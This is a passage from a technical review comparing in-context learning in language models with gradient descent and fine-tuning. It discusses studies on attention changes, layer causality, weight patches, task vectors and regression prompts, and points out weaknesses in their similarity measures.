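The measure of attention to the query has a related problem, because it compares raw attention and not the changes in it. Deutch and colleagues replaced it with the cosine between the changes. They then computed both corrected measures for models that had never been trained. Such a model can't learn from its prompt, so a similarity found there cannot come from a learned algorithm. These are the averages over the five data sets for which they report the baselines:

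| Similarity of prompting and fine-tuning | Trained model | Untrained model | Untrained except embeddings and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Pretraining makes no difference for the attention outputs. Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the model itself. The second row is less clear, because the trained model scores higher than the untrained one, but much of its lead comes from a single data set, where it scores 0.31 against 0.05.

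### Layer causality

Prompting and fine-tuning also pass information through the layers differently. In a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers below it, a restriction Deutch and colleagues call "layer causality". In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on all the layers above, because the error is measured at the output and is propagated back through them.

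They designed a version of gradient descent that satisfies this constraint. After each attention layer, the model's final readout turns the intermediate result into a prediction of the next token. The procedure uses the error in that prediction to update only that layer, and it processes the tokens one at a time.

Averaged over the six data sets, similarity with prompting rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the changes in attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the changes in attention weights, though both fell on AGNews. The modified procedure also scored clearly higher than the untrained models on attention weights, and mostly slightly higher on attention outputs. Deutch and colleagues caution that the modified procedure may score higher just because its much larger gradients move the layers further, and they did not tune its learning rate.

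Layer causality prevents a transformer's layers from all receiving their ordinary fine-tuning updates during the forward pass. The transformer could still contain a small model and train it, because the small model's backward pass could run in the transformer's later layers. Deutch and colleagues cite a 2023 construction of this kind by Panigrahi and colleagues, but know of no evidence that real language models contain such a model.

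### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the prompt's examples

Shen and colleagues compared outputs rather than internal changes. They prompted LLaMA-7B with 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples from AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (the last two test whether one statement follows from another). They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples, changing either all the weights or only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the network or near the top.

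They used three measures. Accuracy is the share of answers for which the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common. Overlap cosine similarity also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens. For reference, they computed token overlap and overlap cosine similarity between prompts with the same examples in different orders.

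All the fine-tuned versions differed clearly from the prompted model, and by more than two orderings of a prompt differed from each other. Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

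Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results with 8 examples to overfitting. Some of the errors may also come from answers in the wrong format. SST-2 and RTE have only two labels, so a model that always answered with one of the two, picked at random, would be right about half the time.

The output measures have a more serious weakness. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had low overlap. A low score between prompting and fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out that prompting works like gradient descent with other settings. The third measure also penalizes unimportant disagreements heavily. If two models share six of their top ten tokens, it divides their similarity by two, even if the other four tokens have almost no probability.

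### Whether this tests a small model inside the transformer

Deutch and colleagues point out that researchers use "gradient descent" to mean two different things. Dai and colleagues mean changing the language model's own weights to reduce its error, while von Oswald and colleagues mean fitting a separate, very simple model whose gradient has a short formula. Fine-tuning is a fair test of Dai and colleagues' claim, and the results above count heavily against that claim.

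This is a poor test of the second claim, because a network built to do gradient descent can fail it. Shen and colleagues chose the value matrix because the construction stores the small model's starting weights $W_0$ there. But suppose a network consists of exactly one constructed layer, with the query masked. On the earlier prompt with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels 2 and −1, it takes the step $\Delta W=(1,\,-0.5)$ and predicts 0.5 for the query $(1,1)$. If we remove the examples and write $\Delta W$ into the value matrix instead, the query has nothing to attend to, so the layer adds nothing and the prediction is 0. Fine-tuning this layer on the two examples, one at a time and without context, would not change its weights, because they would have no effect on the output.

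In a real language model the query has many tokens that attend to one another, so the failure would be less extreme. The example still shows that the value matrix is not simply the small model. To have the same effect as the prompt, the update would have to change whichever earlier part of the network writes the small model's first prediction into the query's token.

### Newer comparisons with fine-tuning

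Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom worked on the LLaMA-7B comparison, studied the same question in newer models. In *IA2*, they compared the attention outputs of Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models at the answer tokens, once with examples in the prompt and once after fine-tuning on the same examples. The outputs were not aligned. They were most alike in the first and last layers and least alike in the middle layers, where Mishra and colleagues expect the model to process the examples as a set.

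They then trained the weights so that the model's attention outputs without examples matched its outputs with examples, and afterwards fine-tuned on the labels. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B reached 85.4 per cent accuracy with prompting, 65.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.4 per cent with the two-stage method. So changing the weights can have much of the effect of a prompt, but fine-tuning on a handful of labels alone doesn't produce that change.

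*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports a much closer match between prompting and fine-tuning. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, 16 examples and six short tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or adding 7 to a number. The prompted model answered 89.3 per cent of test items correctly, and four kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 86.5 and 88.2 per cent. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81 to 83 per cent of items. The shifts that prompting and fine-tuning caused in the last layer's output had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82.

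This agreement also appears without gradient descent. In the main experiment, Skianis and Likas asked four frontier language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to edit the small model's weights directly, and blocked any use of gradients. The edited models matched the prompted model on 83 to 85 per cent of items, about as closely as the fine-tuned ones. Any method that gets the answers right will look similar to prompting at the last layer, where the hidden state is close to becoming an answer. But when the queries were reworded as questions and answers, prompting kept 89 per cent accuracy, while one fine-tuning method, which changes a single matrix, fell to 48 per cent.

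### Context as a change to the feed-forward weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revive the weight-update view in a form that needs no linear attention. They look at the feed-forward network, or MLP, that follows attention in each block. Let $W$ be its first weight matrix, $a$ the attention output for a query without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. They ask which change to $W$ would make up for removing the context, and the smallest such change is

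$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying out gives $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$, so the rest of the MLP receives exactly the same input as before. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank 1. With residual connections, the block also needs a change to a bias vector. The result extends to any number of blocks. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the patched and original computations agreed to about one part in a million.

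All of this is exact, softmax included. But each query needs its own patch. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and suppose the context changes the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ for one query and from $(0,1)$ to $(0,3)$ for another. The two patches are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update for the first query has no effect on the second. Gradient descent produces one updated model that answers every query, whereas this formula uses the answer that attention has already computed for each query.

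Dherin and colleagues also add the context tokens one by one and write the resulting sequence of patches as gradient descent. The loss at each step is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta_i^{\top}W)$, where $\Delta_i$ comes from the patch itself. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. The description applies to every prompt and even to random weights. It becomes gradient descent on the labels only when the weights of a linear attention layer are specially chosen, as in the construction.

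For softmax attention, the evidence that the patches track a real task comes from comparing them with fine-tuning in a transformer trained on regression. The patches and fine-tuning lowered the test error similarly and changed the weights in similar directions, but this result does not extend to language models. In another regression experiment, Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed patch to many queries, and it approximated the effect of the context well on new queries. Skianis and Likas tried a fixed rank-1 patch of this kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B and got an average accuracy of 13 per cent, although they tuned only its layer and size.

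### Examples with scores

A prompt can also show several scored answers to the same question and ask for a better one. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its score, usually after subtracting the average score.

Their construction follows that of von Oswald and colleagues. Each token holds a vector $y_i$ for an answer next to its score $r_i$. The key extracts the score and the value extracts the answer, so linear attention changes the hidden state $h$ to

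$$h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,y_i .$$

This equals a REINFORCE step on $h$ if the scores average zero and the output layer compares $h$ directly with the answer vectors. The average affects the direction of the update. If two answers have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and raw scores of 80 and 60, the update moves $h$ towards both. Subtracting the average changes the scores to 10 and −10, and the update then moves $h$ towards the first answer and away from the second.

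Kaneko and Baldwin used raw scores in their experiments, so they claim only an analogy for those results. Across five open models, on a reading benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark, an answer's score correlated at 0.49 to 0.74 with how much the prompt raised its probability. Shuffling the scores removed the correlation, so the models do use the scores. The changes in probability also had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with the changes produced by one actual REINFORCE step.

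A less specific explanation also fits these results. The prompt ends with an instruction to produce a higher-scoring answer, and a model that follows this instruction will favour answers like the high-scoring ones. REINFORCE also favours them, so the changes from prompting and from REINFORCE should point in similar directions whatever the model computes.

### Numerical problems written as text

Researchers could more easily test the small-model claim by giving a language model a regression problem as text and comparing its answers with those of a gradient step. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test. It compares TinyLlama-1.1B's mean squared error on linear problems $y=Wx$ with that of one gradient step from zero and of GD++, and uses sine waves as a harder case. But the paper reports no results for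 this test. Its results for pretrained models come from GPT and Gemini models on a classification task, without a gradient-descent baseline.

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested how Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights predict numbers. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes with known kernels and gave the models up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text. With more examples, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, the best method for such data when the kernel is known. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

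The models' errors were also well below those from copying the label of the nearest input, which Akata and colleagues take as a sign that the models do more than recall earlier values. But that baseline is weak because the noise had the same variance as the functions themselves, so always answering zero is never worse on average than copying one noisy label. Gaussian-process regression is the more informative comparison, but like least squares for linear problems, it doesn't show how the models reach their predictions. Both a direct solution and many steps of the kernel gradient descent studied by Cheng and colleagues can approach the same predictions.

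Akata and colleagues also calculated which kernel makes the models' predictions most probable. It was usually one for rough functions, even when the true functions were smooth. This was partly an artefact, because rough kernels give broad predictions that fit almost any answer. After a correction for this, smoother kernels fitted better in some cases, but the models still seemed biased towards functions that vary over short distances.

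### Recognising a task the model already knows

The main rival account is that examples mostly tell a language model which familiar task to perform. Xie and colleagues formalised this in 2022 as Bayesian inference, in which the prompt makes some known tasks $t$ more probable than others:

$$P(y\mid x,\text{examples})=\sum_t P(t\mid\text{examples})\,P(y\mid x,t).$$

The formula does not fit a new function to the labels, which would explain why 8 examples help LLaMA-7B more in its prompt than in fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and uses what it learned about it in pretraining.

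Dherin and colleagues review the evidence on both sides. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, and performance dropped little, which would be surprising if the model were fitting those labels. Wei and colleagues later found that the result depends on model size, and that larger models start to learn from switched labels.

Recognition can also be observed inside the network. Examples shift the hidden state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction for every query, and this direction is called a task vector. Skianis and Likas wrote this vector into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that the model added it to every input, and tested the model without examples.

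| Task | Accuracy with 16 examples in the prompt | Accuracy with the task vector only |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Present to past tense | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| Opposites | 93.6% | 85.5% |
| English to French | 86.8% | 48.4% |
| Add 7 | 83.9% | 0.7% |
| Double the number | 80.6% | 0.3% |

One fixed vector reproduces most of the examples' effect on the first three tasks, as the recognition account predicts, but almost none of it on arithmetic. A simple script chose where to add the vector and how strongly, so a better-placed vector might have a larger effect. But the random functions of Akata and colleagues are harder for the recognition account to explain, because each function is new and the model has to work out its values from the prompt.
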